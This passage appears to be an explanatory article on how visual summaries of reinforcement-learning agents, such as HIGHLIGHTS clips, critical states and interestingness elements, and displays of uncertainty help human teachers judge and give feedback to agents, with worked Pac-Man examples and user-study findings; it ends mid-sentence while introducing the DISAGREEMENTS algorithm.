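# Visual summaries of agent behaviour and displays of uncertainty for human teachers

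## What a human teacher has to judge, and why watching an agent is slow

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot body. If a programmer can write down a score for the agent to maximise, training can run without a human judge. For many tasks nobody can write that score, so human teachers guide the agent instead by rating what it did, comparing two of its attempts or suggesting a better move. Agents produce far more behaviour than a teacher can look at, so researchers have built displays that condense it. Some show a few clips, some add explanations to a clip or lay out many behaviours on a map, and some mark where the agent, or the software that learns from the teacher, is uncertain.

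### A Pac-Man player

Several studies of agent behaviour use the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze, eats pellets and avoids four ghosts. Amir and Amir's *HIGHLIGHTS* (2018), a paper on picking short clips out of an agent's play, uses a version that awards 10 points for an ordinary pellet and 50 for a power pellet. A power pellet makes the ghosts edible for a while, and each ghost eaten earns 200 points.

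A state is the situation at one moment, including where Pac-Man and the ghosts are and which pellets remain. An action is a move up, down, left or right. The reward is the number of points the player receives after an action. The policy is the player's rule for choosing an action in each state. It can be deterministic, with one fixed action per state, or stochastic, with a probability for each action (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). A trajectory is a sequence of states and the actions taken in them, and a clip is a short trajectory shown on a teacher's screen.

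The agent tries to maximise the sum of its rewards over time, and a greedy move can spoil that. Suppose the left turn at a junction leads to a pellet with a ghost close behind it, while the right turn leads down an empty corridor to a power pellet. Left pays 10 points at once and right pays nothing yet. To compare them the agent needs Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the agent's estimate of the total future reward if it takes that action and then follows its policy. One standard method, Q-learning, corrects the estimate after every move:

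$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ the new state, $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards and $\alpha$ the size of the correction. If the old estimate is 60, the move earns 10, the best Q-value in the new state is 100, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the estimate rises to 64. After enough moves, the right turn should have the highest Q-value.

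People cannot predict how a trained agent will behave just from the points it gets for each event. For *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), researchers trained Pac-Man agents with different preferences, one for ordinary pellets and another for edible ghosts, and found that the reward values did not map directly onto what the agents went after. Although they had trained the agents themselves, they had to watch each agent's actions and Q-values over several full games to learn what it preferred.

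### Ratings, comparisons and advice

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and sorts the many ways a teacher can respond to an agent's behaviour, partly by what each demands of the teacher.

To give scalar approval, the teacher rates one action, a stretch of play or a whole game with a number or a thumbs up or down. This takes a single click, but the teacher has to use the scale consistently, so that a 7 given in the morning means the same as a 7 given after lunch. In a pairwise comparison, the teacher doesn't need a scale but has to look at two behaviours and say which is better. To give advice, the teacher suggests a better action. Advice carries more information than a thumbs down but is harder to give, because the teacher has to imagine what would have happened after the suggested action and judge that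 it would have gone better.

Advising an agent also takes effort that is easy to miss, because a person waiting for the right moment to speak has to keep watching. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor let a teacher suggest only a limited number of moves to a learning Pac-Man player, and found that the same amount of advice had different effects depending on when it came. Their teacher was another program, so fatigue was not a factor. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* considers help from humans, and counts the teacher's attention separately from the advice.

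### How comparisons become a reward

Pairwise comparison became the standard form largely through *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind (2017). They reported that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Their system trained a reward model, a learned function that predicts how highly a human teacher would rate a behaviour, and the agent maximised the predicted reward without access to the game's own score.

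The link between the teacher's clicks and the reward model is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Let $R_A$ be the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of clip A, and $R_B$ the same sum for clip B. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

Suppose Pac-Man eats a power pellet and chases a ghost in clip A, and moves down a corridor he has already emptied in clip B. The reward model gives A a total of 2.0 and B a total of 1.0, so $P(A \succ B) = 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72)$, or about 0.73. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the teacher's answer. The penalty is 0.31 if the teacher picks A and 1.31 if the teacher picks B, perhaps because the task was to stay away from ghosts. When the teacher picks B, training moves the two totals towards each other and eventually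 past each other. Adding 5 to both totals would leave the probability unchanged, because it depends only on the difference between them.

People misclick, and they sometimes judge the same pair differently. Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten was random, which lowers the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.71 and keeps every prediction below 0.95, however much the two clips differ. They counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded "can't tell" answers. Another common adjustment multiplies both totals by a rationality coefficient, $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ the model assumes the teacher chooses at random, and at $\beta = 3$ the original 0.73 rises to 0.95.

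The same formula can be used for other kinds of feedback. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) treated a correction as a preference for the corrected clip over the original, and a demonstration as a preference for the demonstrated behaviour over random play. For ratings, they instead fitted the summed reward directly to the rating. They compared six forms of feedback in ten simulated environments. Judgements about features of the behaviour generally trained the best agents, with exceptions such as a swimming robot that learned best from demonstrations. But a program generated all the feedback, so the ranking doesn't account for the time and effort each form would take a person.

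### Where the hours go

The simplest way to check an agent is to watch it, but most of what it does is dull to watch. Amir and Amir give the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. A viewer may give up early or stop paying attention, and so miss the few moments that matter. Watching for longer is only a partial remedy, because there are too many possible situations to see them all. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018) point out in *Agent Strategy Summarization* that even a very experienced driver has never met, or even considered, many of the states that a car's software might face.

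In the 2017 experiments, an Atari agent trained for 50 million timesteps. At about 15 timesteps per second of video, that is more than 900 hours of play, which would take over five weeks to watch without a break. The teachers compared 5,500 pairs of 1.7-second clips, so they saw roughly half of one per cent of the play.

Contractors needed 3 to 5 seconds per answer, and each experiment with real people took between 30 minutes and 5 hours. For simulated robots, whose tasks were mostly as simple as moving to the right, Christiano and colleagues collected 700 comparisons per task and came close to the results of training on the true reward. They chose that number themselves and made one run per task with human labels, so the result shows that 700 comparisons were enough, but not that they were necessary. Later writers sometimes treat the figure as a minimum. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison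 for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2017 paper for the claim that a robot walking forward requires over 700 comparisons. Teaching a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, took 900 comparisons and less than an hour.

Shortening the clips saves only so much time, because with very short clips raters spent much of their time working out what was going on. Past a certain length, the time per answer grew in proportion to the length of the clip, and the researchers looked for the shortest clip at which this held. In the game Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

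A teacher also cannot do all the judging at the start of training. When the researchers collected comparisons only then, the reward model fitted the agent's clumsy early play but not its later play. One Pong agent trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long, repetitive rallies.

The contractors were told to play each Atari game for five minutes, then pick the two-second clip in which "better things happen", going only by what they could see and ignoring how the agent had got there. A Pac-Man clip that ends with a pellet eaten would win such a comparison, even if the same habit regularly led the player into a dead end ten seconds later. A teacher could answer thousands of these comparisons without ever judging whether the agent's policy can be trusted with the whole maze.

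### Five steps from agent to feedback

*Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) divides the process from agent to feedback into five steps, which makes it easier to see what a given display changes.

1. Data sampling picks which behaviours the teacher will see.
2. Visual transformation turns them into something visible, such as a clip, a chart or an annotated frame.
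3. The interactive display puts this on the screen and lets the teacher open, filter or enlarge parts of it.
4. In analysis and interaction the teacher explores and compares.
5. Feedback converts the teacher's decision into training data.

Shi applies the scheme to six interfaces, three for reinforcement learning agents and three for language models. The simplest is plain pairwise comparison, in which the teacher watches two unprocessed clips and chooses between them with the arrow keys. Shi's table lists its sampling as random, but the 2017 system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed the teacher those on which its reward predictors disagreed most.

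Shi's list has no policy summaries, explanatory overlays or uncertainty displays in it, but they fit the scheme without strain.

| Kind of display | Steps it changes | What is different for the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Policy summary: a small set of clips or sentences that conveys general behaviour | Sampling; also visual transformation if the summary is in words | A few chosen moments replace hours of play |
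| Saliency map (a colour overlay on the inputs that most affect a decision) or bars for separate parts of the expected reward | Visual transformation | The same clip, with reasons added |
| Map of many behaviours | Visual transformation, interactive display, analysis; feedback too if the teacher compares whole groups | One judgement can cover many clips |
| Uncertainty display | Visual transformation; sampling too if the uncertainty decides which cases appear | Doubtful cases stand out or come first |

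Changing how people give feedback can quickly produce more comparisons for training. The labellers for InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, ranked four to nine answers at a time. Shi notes that the training used every pair the ranking implied, which comes to 36 comparisons for nine answers.

An improvement at one step may not carry over to the next. A teacher may understand an agent better after step four and still click the same button at step five. Better clicks may not produce a better agent, because the result also depends on the reward model and the training that follows.

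### Whose uncertainty, and about what

"The agent is uncertain here" can mean at least three things, and a teacher ought to react differently to each.

The agent may be uncertain about its action. At a junction, for example, the Q-values for left and right may be nearly equal, or a stochastic policy may give each turn a probability of about one half. Amir and colleagues suggest using the distribution of Q-values in a state to judge both how important a choice is and how uncertain the agent is about it. But near-equal Q-values can occur either because the agent has not yet learned which turn is better or because both turns are equally good and no teacher's help is needed. A barely trained agent can also have widely separated Q-values that are wrong.

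Uncertainty about the outcome is different, because it can remain even when the agent's choice of action is certain. The ghosts in the version that Amir and Amir used chase Pac-Man with 80% probability and otherwise move at random, so more training will not make them predictable. Suppose a dash for the power pellet brings 100 points if the ghost chases and 600 if it does not. The average is 200, so the dash has the same Q-value as a quiet corridor with a certain 200 points, and a display of Q-values alone would not distinguish the gamble from the safe route.

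The reward model's uncertainty is about what the teacher wants. Christiano and colleagues estimated it by training an ensemble of three reward predictors on different random samples of the teacher's answers and measuring the variance between their predictions. If the predictors put the chance that the teacher prefers clip A at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the disagreement is large. If all three give 0.5, the average is the same but there is no disagreement. Choosing the pairs with the most disagreement is a form of active learning, in which the algorithm selects the cases the teacher judges. The researchers called their version crude, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

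A Pac-Man agent can hunt ghosts without hesitation even when the reward model is highly uncertain whether the teacher wants it to. The teacher can resolve that uncertainty with a few comparisons, but they won't help predict which way a ghost will turn next.

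## Picking out the moments where the choice of action matters

The value of a policy summary depends on which clips it contains. Clips taken at random mostly show whatever the agent does most often, which for Pac-Man may be eating pellets in a quiet corridor. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm of Amir and Amir looks for moments when a different action would have changed the outcome a lot. They give the example of a driver who misses a turn in a city, but can take the next one and arrive at about the same time. Missing a highway exit can mean a long detour, so a summary of a self-driving car should show what it does at the exit. Sports scouts watch similar compilations of a player's games, but those tend to leave out failures, and Amir and Amir want to include them.

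### How HIGHLIGHTS builds a summary

HIGHLIGHTS gives every state a score, called state importance, which is the difference between the highest and the lowest Q-value in that state:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

The score is close to zero when all four moves lead to about the same future reward, and high when one move leads to a power pellet and another into a ghost. Saulières traces the measure to Clouse's 1996 work, and Torrey and Taylor had already used it to decide when their teacher program should give its limited advice.

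The algorithm runs the trained agent through a number of simulated games and holds two things in memory. One is a rolling record of the latest 40 states and the actions taken in them. The other is a priority queue, a list sorted by importance, with room for five clips. At each move it does the following:

1. It adds the new state and action to the rolling record and deletes the oldest entry if the record is full.
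2. It computes the importance of the new state from the agent's own Q-values.
3. If the queue has a free place, the state takes it. If the queue is full, the state gets in only if it is more important than the least important state there, which then drops out along with its clip.
4. Ten moves after a state has entered the queue, the algorithm saves the rolling record as that state's clip. The clip therefore has 29 states of lead-in, the important state and ten states of aftermath.
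5. Once a state has entered, the algorithm considers no other state for the queue until 50 moves later.

Each clip includes a lead-in and aftermath because a single action means little without context. The gap of 50 moves is longer than a clip, so two clips from the same game cannot overlap, but it can also make the algorithm miss a more important state. Suppose a state with an importance of 20 enters the queue and a state with an importance of 80 follows 25 moves later. The algorithm skips the second state, and the clip of the first ends 15 moves before it. An offline version could compare all the states before choosing, but Amir and Amir preferred to choose during play because it takes less time and memory and can run while the agent is still training.

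In the experiments, HIGHLIGHTS selected five clips of 40 states each from 50 simulated games, so a viewer saw 200 states. If each game lasted 1,000 moves, that would be 0.4% of the 50,000 states in those games. The computer still has to play all 50 games, but a viewer only has to watch the clips.

The score doesn't account for similarity between states, so all five clips could show nearly the same escape from a ghost. Amir and Amir also built a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, that compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary and keeps the one with the higher score.

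### Three junctions, two rankings

Suppose Pac-Man reaches three junctions during a game, each with four possible moves. At junction A, every direction is safe and leads to some pellets. At B, a ghost is waiting on the right, but the other three directions are safe. At C, ghosts are closing in from three directions, and only the left turn is an escape.

| Junction | Q-values (left, right, up, down) | Highest minus lowest | Best minus second best |
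|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 8.5, 8, 7.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 10, 2, 9.5, 9 | 8 | 0.5 |
| C | 10, 3, 3, 3 | 7 | 7 |

HIGHLIGHTS would rank B first, then C, then A. If the score is instead the gap between the best two actions, C ranks first and B ties with A. The order changes because the first score depends on the worst move available, even if no sensible player would make it. At B the agent could do well with any of three moves, and the score reaches 8 only because turning right is so much worse. At C the agent must pick the one good move to do well.

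*I Don't Think So* (2021), a paper on comparing two agents, credits the second score to *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) and uses it for its own HIGHLIGHTS baseline. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* also uses it. The second score addresses a weakness that Amir and Amir had noted in their own measure, its sensitivity to the number of possible actions. Adding a fifth, disastrous move to junction A would raise the highest-minus-lowest score, although a competent agent would play exactly as before. The gap between the best two moves would stay at 0.5.

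But the second score can also miss important junctions. If the Q-values at a junction are 10, 10, 2 and 2, the gap between the best two is zero, although half of the moves are terrible. A teacher who wants to know whether the agent avoids disasters would probably want to see that junction, and B as well, so the first score suits that teacher better. The second score is better for a teacher who wants to see the agent find the only good move.

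Neither score guarantees an informative clip. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied the original score to a small version of Pac-Man and found that, when the task was to eat, the highest-scoring states had Pac-Man right next to the food. These states score highly because eating the pellet is worth much more than walking away from it. But almost any agent will eat a pellet one step away, so a viewer would learn more from seeing how the agent reached it.

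*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) reports a different problem, which arose when the researchers tried to show people what would have happened if an agent had made another move. In states with a large gap in Q-values, the agent had such a strong incentive to get back on course that it returned to its original path after one changed move, so the real and alternative clips were almost identical. For their main study, the researchers instead chose states with a method based on the value of the last state. They also tried sampling states by how often the agent visited them, which shows its typical behaviour.

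Importance scores tend to leave out typical behaviour. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in an earlier survey with the same title as Saulières's, observe that such scores favour extremes, the states in which the agent could do far worse than its best action. They consider this useful where mistakes have serious consequences. But a viewer who sees only these states may still not know how the agent gets from one to the next, and in a complex environment the clips may be so far apart in time that they are hard to interpret together.

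### Choosing the better Pac-Man player

Amir and Amir tested whether HIGHLIGHTS helps people judge agents, using agents whose quality they already knew. They trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, which averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points respectively. In Experiment 1, 40 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read a tutorial on the rules and passed a quiz. They then watched summaries of two agents side by side and chose the one they would like to play on their behalf. Each correct choice earned them ten cents. The clips did not show the score, so participants had to judge the agents by their behaviour.

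The study compared HIGHLIGHTS with two baselines. One showed random clips of the agent's play, and the other showed the first clips, as a viewer with limited time would see by watching from the start. Each participant judged three pairs of agents with all three kinds of summary, making nine choices in total.

People chose the better player more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with either alternative. The odds ratio was 2.38 against random clips and 12.09 against first clips. An odds ratio multiplies the odds of being right, not the percentage. If a viewer is right 60% of the time with random clips, the odds are 1.5 to 1. Multiplying them by 2.38 gives 3.57 to 1, or about 78%. On the scale that Amir and Amir use, 2.38 is a small effect and 12.09 a large one. For the comparison with random clips, they report a p-value of 0.001, but the test statistic next to it, 6.93, corresponds to about 0.008,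 which is weaker evidence but still well under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The gain over random clips was significant for only one of the three pairs, the players trained for 400 and 2,000 games. Amir and Amir think the players trained for 200 and 400 games were too similar to tell apart with any summary, while those trained for 200 and 2,000 games were different enough that random clips sufficed. In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips for all three pairs, with an odds ratio of 3.06, so the advantage probably doesn't depend on one pair.

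The gain over first clips was significant for every pair of players, but that odds ratio is large partly because the first clips were so bad. They misled people most on what should have been the easiest choice, between the weakest and the strongest player. Amir and Amir suspect that the strongest player took more risks early in the game, so people saw the risks but not the points that came later. Participants often called this player risky, and one predicted that its turns would get it killed before the other player.

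Every summary consisted of five clips of 40 states, whichever method picked them, so Experiment 1 measured how well people judged after a fixed amount of viewing. It did not measure how much time HIGHLIGHTS saves, which would require finding out how long people must watch ordinary play to judge equally well. The 0.4% calculated above describes the reduction in material to watch, but does not show how many full games a viewer would have needed.

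Participants also rated how sure they were of each choice, and their confidence did not track their accuracy. On the pair where HIGHLIGHTS helped most compared with random clips, it did not make them more confident. On one of the other two pairs they were more confident with HIGHLIGHTS, and on the other they were more confident with random clips. (The paper labels both of these as the easy pair, so one label must be a mistake.) Amir and Amir suggest that people who see a short summary may think it was enough because they don't know what it left out. Teachers' confidence is therefore a poor basis for deciding when they have watched enough.

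In a separate task, participants compared two summaries of the same player and said which was more helpful. On a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 favours HIGHLIGHTS, the median was 6 against first clips and 5 against random clips. The preference was significant only for the strongest player. That player could escape from ghosts, reach a power pellet and then eat the ghosts. Its HIGHLIGHTS summary showed this, but only some of the random summaries did. The players with less training had fewer skills to show. Amir and Amir also suggest that the algorithm may have picked worse moments for these players because their Q-values were less accurate.

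The experiment covers one game, and choosing between two players is simpler than deciding what to correct in one of them. Even so, HIGHLIGHTS remains a standard point of comparison. *From Actions to Words* (2025), a paper on written summaries, used it as the baseline in its user study.

### Critical states and when to trust a policy

A person supervising an agent also needs to know when to step in. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues designed a summary for this purpose in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018). A critical state is one in which the agent's choice of action matters a great deal. A car on an empty highway can speed up or slow down a little without consequences, but if a car in front of it brakes hard, it must brake too.

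Huang and colleagues define critical states in two ways. Under one definition, a state is critical if the entropy of the agent's policy there is below a threshold. Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices. With four actions, it is 2 bits, the maximum, when each has a 25% chance, and about 0.24 bits when one has a 97% chance and the others have 1% each. This definition works only if the agent acts randomly where nothing is at stake. Ordinary training may produce an agent that always picks the same action in a given state, which would make every state look critical. They therefore used maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for acting as randomly as it can while still earning points.

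The other definition uses Q-values and compares the best action with the average over all of them:

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of actions and $t$ is the threshold. The left side estimates how much the agent would lose by picking its next action at random. It is 0.75 at junction A, about 2.4 at B and 5.25 at C. With a threshold of 2, B and C are critical and the harmless junction A is not. The one bad move in four at B raises its score somewhat, but not above C's, whereas the highest-minus-lowest score ranks B above C. Huang and colleagues found the Q-value definition more reliable in practice, because an agent can learn tricks that make its actions look random without changing what happens.

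All these Q-value scores need a list of separate actions. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) criticises earlier summary methods for this requirement, since a robot's motors or a steering wheel can take any value in a range. Huang and colleagues met the requirement by dividing the steering range into 200 steps.

Viewers are meant to check the summary against their own knowledge of the task. If a self-driving car treats an empty crosswalk as critical and brakes hard for it, the viewer sees a false alarm. If none of its critical states has a pedestrian in the road, the viewer should suspect that the car doesn't treat that situation as critical. If the car recognises a critical state but takes the wrong action, the viewer can see the mistake. The viewer can then refuse to use the car, or use it and take over in the situations it seems unable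 to handle.

Huang and colleagues first tested how people react to each kind of error in a study with 72 participants. It used the game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball. The researchers put together each set of critical states by hand so that it contained at most one kind of error. A comparison group saw no states and read only that the policy won 95% of its games. A wrong action in a critical state clearly lowered people's trust. False alarms and missing states did not lower trust significantly and made people only slightly more inclined to take control. Nearly half of those who saw an error-free set still wanted to take control when the ball was close to the paddle.

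The main test used two policies for driving on a simulated highway. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once in 700 timesteps. The other had trained for 3,000 iterations and crashed about once in 640 timesteps. The crash rates were close, but the second policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the first could handle. To build each summary, the researchers recorded 10,000 timesteps, sorted the most critical tenth into ten groups of similar states, and showed the most critical state from each group. Of the 60 participants, a third saw these ten states, a third saw the policy's behaviour in random states, and a third watched one minute of driving. Everyone saw both policies.

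Participants then looked at specific traffic situations and rated how likely they would be to take control. Those who had seen the critical states were significantly more likely to take over from the worse policy than from the better one. The other two groups' ratings did not differ significantly between the policies. When asked directly how much they trusted each policy, people who had seen critical states reported more trust in the better one, but the difference was not significant.

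In the same data, averaged over the critical situations, people who had seen either policy's critical states were less likely to take control than people in the other groups. That helps when the policy is good, because needless interventions waste the supervisor's effort. But the summary also made people more willing to leave the worse policy in control, even though they trusted it less than the better one. Participants rated still situations and never had to take the wheel, so the study does not show whether they would have stepped in at the right moment.

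### When the agent misjudges what matters

HIGHLIGHTS and the critical-state method both rely on the agent's own estimates, which are poor if the agent is badly trained. Suppose a beginner agent at Pac-Man has rarely been caught between several ghosts. At junction C its Q-values might be 5, 5, 5 and 4.9, which gives an importance of 0.1, whereas a good player's Q-values gave 7. The junction would not appear in the beginner's summary, although a teacher needs to see it more than almost anything else. Errors in the other direction can fill the summary with harmless moments. Amir and Amir acknowledge the problem, which is especially serious for human teachers because they often join early in training, when the Q-values are least accurate.

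Huang and colleagues have a partial answer, because a viewer of their method's output can learn from a strange critical state, such as an empty crosswalk, that the agent has misunderstood something. They suspect that such a policy will fail outside the situations it trained on even if it scores well inside them, though they leave the question open. But viewers can spot a strange state that is shown much more easily than a critical state that is missing. To notice a missing state, they have to know the task well and guess correctly what else the agent would have treated as critical. In the Pong study, missing states did not significantly reduce people's trust.

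Amir and Amir propose not relying on a single agent to judge importance, for example by combining importance scores from several agents. A stronger player would then give junction C a high score even if the beginner did not. Amir and Amir did not test this, and it would help little if all the agents had trained in the same way and had the same gap.

A more direct remedy is to make the agent act wrongly on purpose and measure what it loses. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define the true criticality of a moment as the expected drop in reward if random actions replace the agent's next $n$ actions:

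$$c(t,n) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{own policy}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid n \text{ random actions from time } t, \text{ then own policy}]$$

The computer plays up to time $t$ and lets the agent continue normally to measure how much reward it collects. It then returns to the same point many times, forces $n$ random actions each time, lets the agent take over again and averages the loss in reward. This requires a simulator that can return to a saved moment or replay the game up to it, and it is too slow for live play. Speed matters less when choosing clips from recorded games.

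The researchers used this measure to check importance scores that take less computation in two Atari games, Pong and the shooting game Beamrider. For agents with Q-values, the score was the highest Q-value minus the lowest, as in HIGHLIGHTS. For agents that output only action probabilities, it was the difference between the highest and lowest log probabilities. The relationship between these scores and the measured loss was weak and noisy. In Beamrider, up to four random actions caused almost no loss at many of the moments with the highest importance scores. In Pong, one agent won nearly every point, but its importance scores were too low for a whole range of situations that did matter. A high game score therefore doesn't prove that an agent can tell which moments are important, and the objection applies to well-trained agents too.

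Still, the easily computed score is informative. In 100 games of Beamrider, 47% of one agent's losses came right after a moment whose score was in the top 5%, as did 22% of another agent's. If the score were unrelated to losses, the figure would be about 5%. Grushin and colleagues conclude that a person who supervised only 5% of decisions could potentially prevent almost half of the first agent's losses. However, the study had no human participants, and a warning just before a loss leaves a supervisor hardly any time to react. Someone reviewing a recording afterwards would not face that time pressure and could start with the high-scoring moments, though these would leave out more than half of each agent's losses.

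Even when the loss is measured, the score still depends partly on the agent. Suppose Pac-Man is about to walk straight into a ghost, and any of the other three moves would save him and bring 100 points. His own policy earns nothing, while a random move earns 75 points on average. The measured criticality is then minus 75, so the worst decision of the game ranks below walking down an empty corridor. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a shorter paper on the same method, notes that a policy may not detect its own failings. Grushin and colleagues argue that the easier-to-compute score, based on the gap in the agent's own estimates, can do better in such cases. The agent chose the fatal move because it had worked well in similar situations, and if the choice of move mattered there, the gap will usually be large here too. They also considered measuring the loss against the best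 possible policy, but rejected this as impractical because finding that policy can be intractable.

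## Picking moments for variety, contrast and prediction

Importance scores don't account for how similar two clips are, what the viewer already knows, or what the viewer has to decide. Other rules select clips that differ from each other, show two agents behaving differently, help a viewer predict what the agent will do, or help a supervisor decide when to stop it.

### HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and the hardest pair

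HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant of HIGHLIGHTS by Amir and Amir, guards against near-duplicates by letting a new state replace only the clip it most resembles, and only if the new state scores higher. This requires a measure of similarity, such as the distance between the lists of numbers that describe two states.

Suppose a summary contains four escapes from ghosts, with importance scores of 80, 75, 70 and 65, and one clip of Pac-Man reaching a power pellet, with a score of 30. If another escape scores 60, HIGHLIGHTS would replace the power pellet clip with it. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would compare the new escape with the most similar escape in the summary and reject the new one because its score is lower. But this rule mainly protects variety that the summary already has. If Pac-Man then eats a ghost for the first time, with a score of 40, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV still compares that clip with the nearest one in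 the summary, however different they are. If the nearest clip is an escape, the algorithm rejects the new clip, and the summary doesn't show the new skill.

Experiment 2, with 48 participants, also tested this variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, on the Pac-Man players. On the hardest pair, the players with 200 and 400 games of training, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with HIGHLIGHTS. Someone who is right half the time with HIGHLIGHTS would be right about 81% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The other two pairs showed no significant difference. Across all pairs, the odds of a correct choice were 5.15 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with random clips, and 3.06 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips.

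Part of the gain on the hardest pair may be luck, because people did worse on it with HIGHLIGHTS than in Experiment 1. The difference was still significant when Amir and Amir pooled the HIGHLIGHTS answers from both experiments. A bigger worry is that the gain depended so much on single clips. When participants explained their choices, they often mentioned that a ghost caught the weaker player in one clip, or that the other player ate ghosts. A summary without the capture might have helped much less. Amir and Amir suggest telling viewers how likely each situation is, so that they don't give one event too much weight.

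Confidence was again an unreliable sign of accuracy. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped people judge better than HIGHLIGHTS did on the hardest pair but not on the easiest, yet it made them more confident on both.

### Common moments, rare moments and escapes from trouble

Variety can also mean showing different kinds of moment. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, look for moments in four ways, using data the agent can collect as it plays.

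The program counts how often the agent visits each state and picks the most and least common ones for the summary. The common states show typical behaviour, while the rare ones may be situations the agent has barely explored or has learned to avoid.

**Execution certainty.** The program measures how evenly the agent has spread its choices over the $N$ available actions in a state:

$$\xi(s) = -\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_{a} p(a \mid s)\,\ln p(a \mid s)$$

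Here $p(a \mid s)$ is the share of visits to state $s$ in which the agent took action $a$. The result is 0 if the agent always took the same action and 1 if it chose all actions equally often.

**Transition value.** A state is a minimum if the agent values it no more than any state that can follow it, and a maximum if the agent values it no less than any state that can follow it.

To choose a sequence, the program builds a graph of all the transitions it has recorded and searches for a likely path from a minimum to a highly valued maximum. The resulting clip shows how the agent recovers from a bad situation and reaches a good one. Saulières describes a related summary made of landmarks, the milestones that an agent tries to reach.

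Frequency and execution certainty are based on counts, so they avoid some of the problems that a beginner agent's inaccurate Q-values cause for importance scores. But Sequeira and Gervasio counted visits during training as well as afterwards, to capture what had been hard to learn. Suppose an agent visits a junction 1,000 times in training and takes each of four turns equally often, then visits it 1,000 times after training and always goes left. The evenness of its choices across all 2,000 visits is 0.77, although the trained agent's choice never varies. A teacher looking for places where the agent needs help would do better to count only recent visits.

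They tested the elements with the game Frogger, in which the player guides frogs across a busy road and then over a river on floating logs to reach lily pads. One agent was good and reached level 4.6 on average. Another detected cars from so far away that it was overcautious, and reached level 2. The third received such a large penalty for drowning that it never jumped onto a log or left level 1. Each of the 82 participants saw six of 11 types of summary, with all three agents side by side, and believed the players were human. The researchers analysed 77 participants' answers.

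Participants rated how far each agent could get and how much help it needed. Sequeira and Gervasio compared the pattern of ratings across the three agents with the agents' actual levels and lost lives. In the table, 0 means the two patterns matched and 1 means they differed as much as possible.

| Clips in the summary | Error about who reaches advanced levels | Error about who needs help |
|---|---|---|
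| Four frequent states | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Four infrequent states | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Two of each | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Four minima | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Four maxima | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Two of each | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| One clip for each of six elements | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence from a minimum to a maximum | 0.12 | 0.02 |

People who saw only frequent states judged correctly how far the agents could get but misjudged which ones needed help. Infrequent states had the opposite effect, and a mixture of the two worked for both questions. More variety did not always help, since the longest summary, which had six kinds of clip, did worse than a single sequence of at most 80 steps. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that the mix of clips confused people, and that the clips of rare and uncertain moments made the agents look worse than they were.

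Another of their measures needs more caution. They asked participants where each player needed practice, and judged the answers by the number of deaths in each part of the game. The agent that feared water never died in the river because it never tried to cross, so a participant who correctly said that it needed practice with the logs would have been marked wrong. The study also included no summary based on state importance, so it can't show whether these elements work better than HIGHLIGHTS.

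### Where two agents part ways

A teacher often has to choose between two agents, for example after training them with different rewards. *I Don't Think So*, by Amitai and Amir, explains why watching a separate summary of each can fail. Two competent agents will probably have the same important states, such as a close escape or the last step before the goal, and do the same thing in them. Their summaries then look alike even if the agents behave differently everywhere else. If the summaries show different situations, the viewer can't tell what the other agent would have done in each.

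Amitai and Amir's algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, puts both agents in the same situation and looks for states in which they choose different actions. One agent leads and the other follows:
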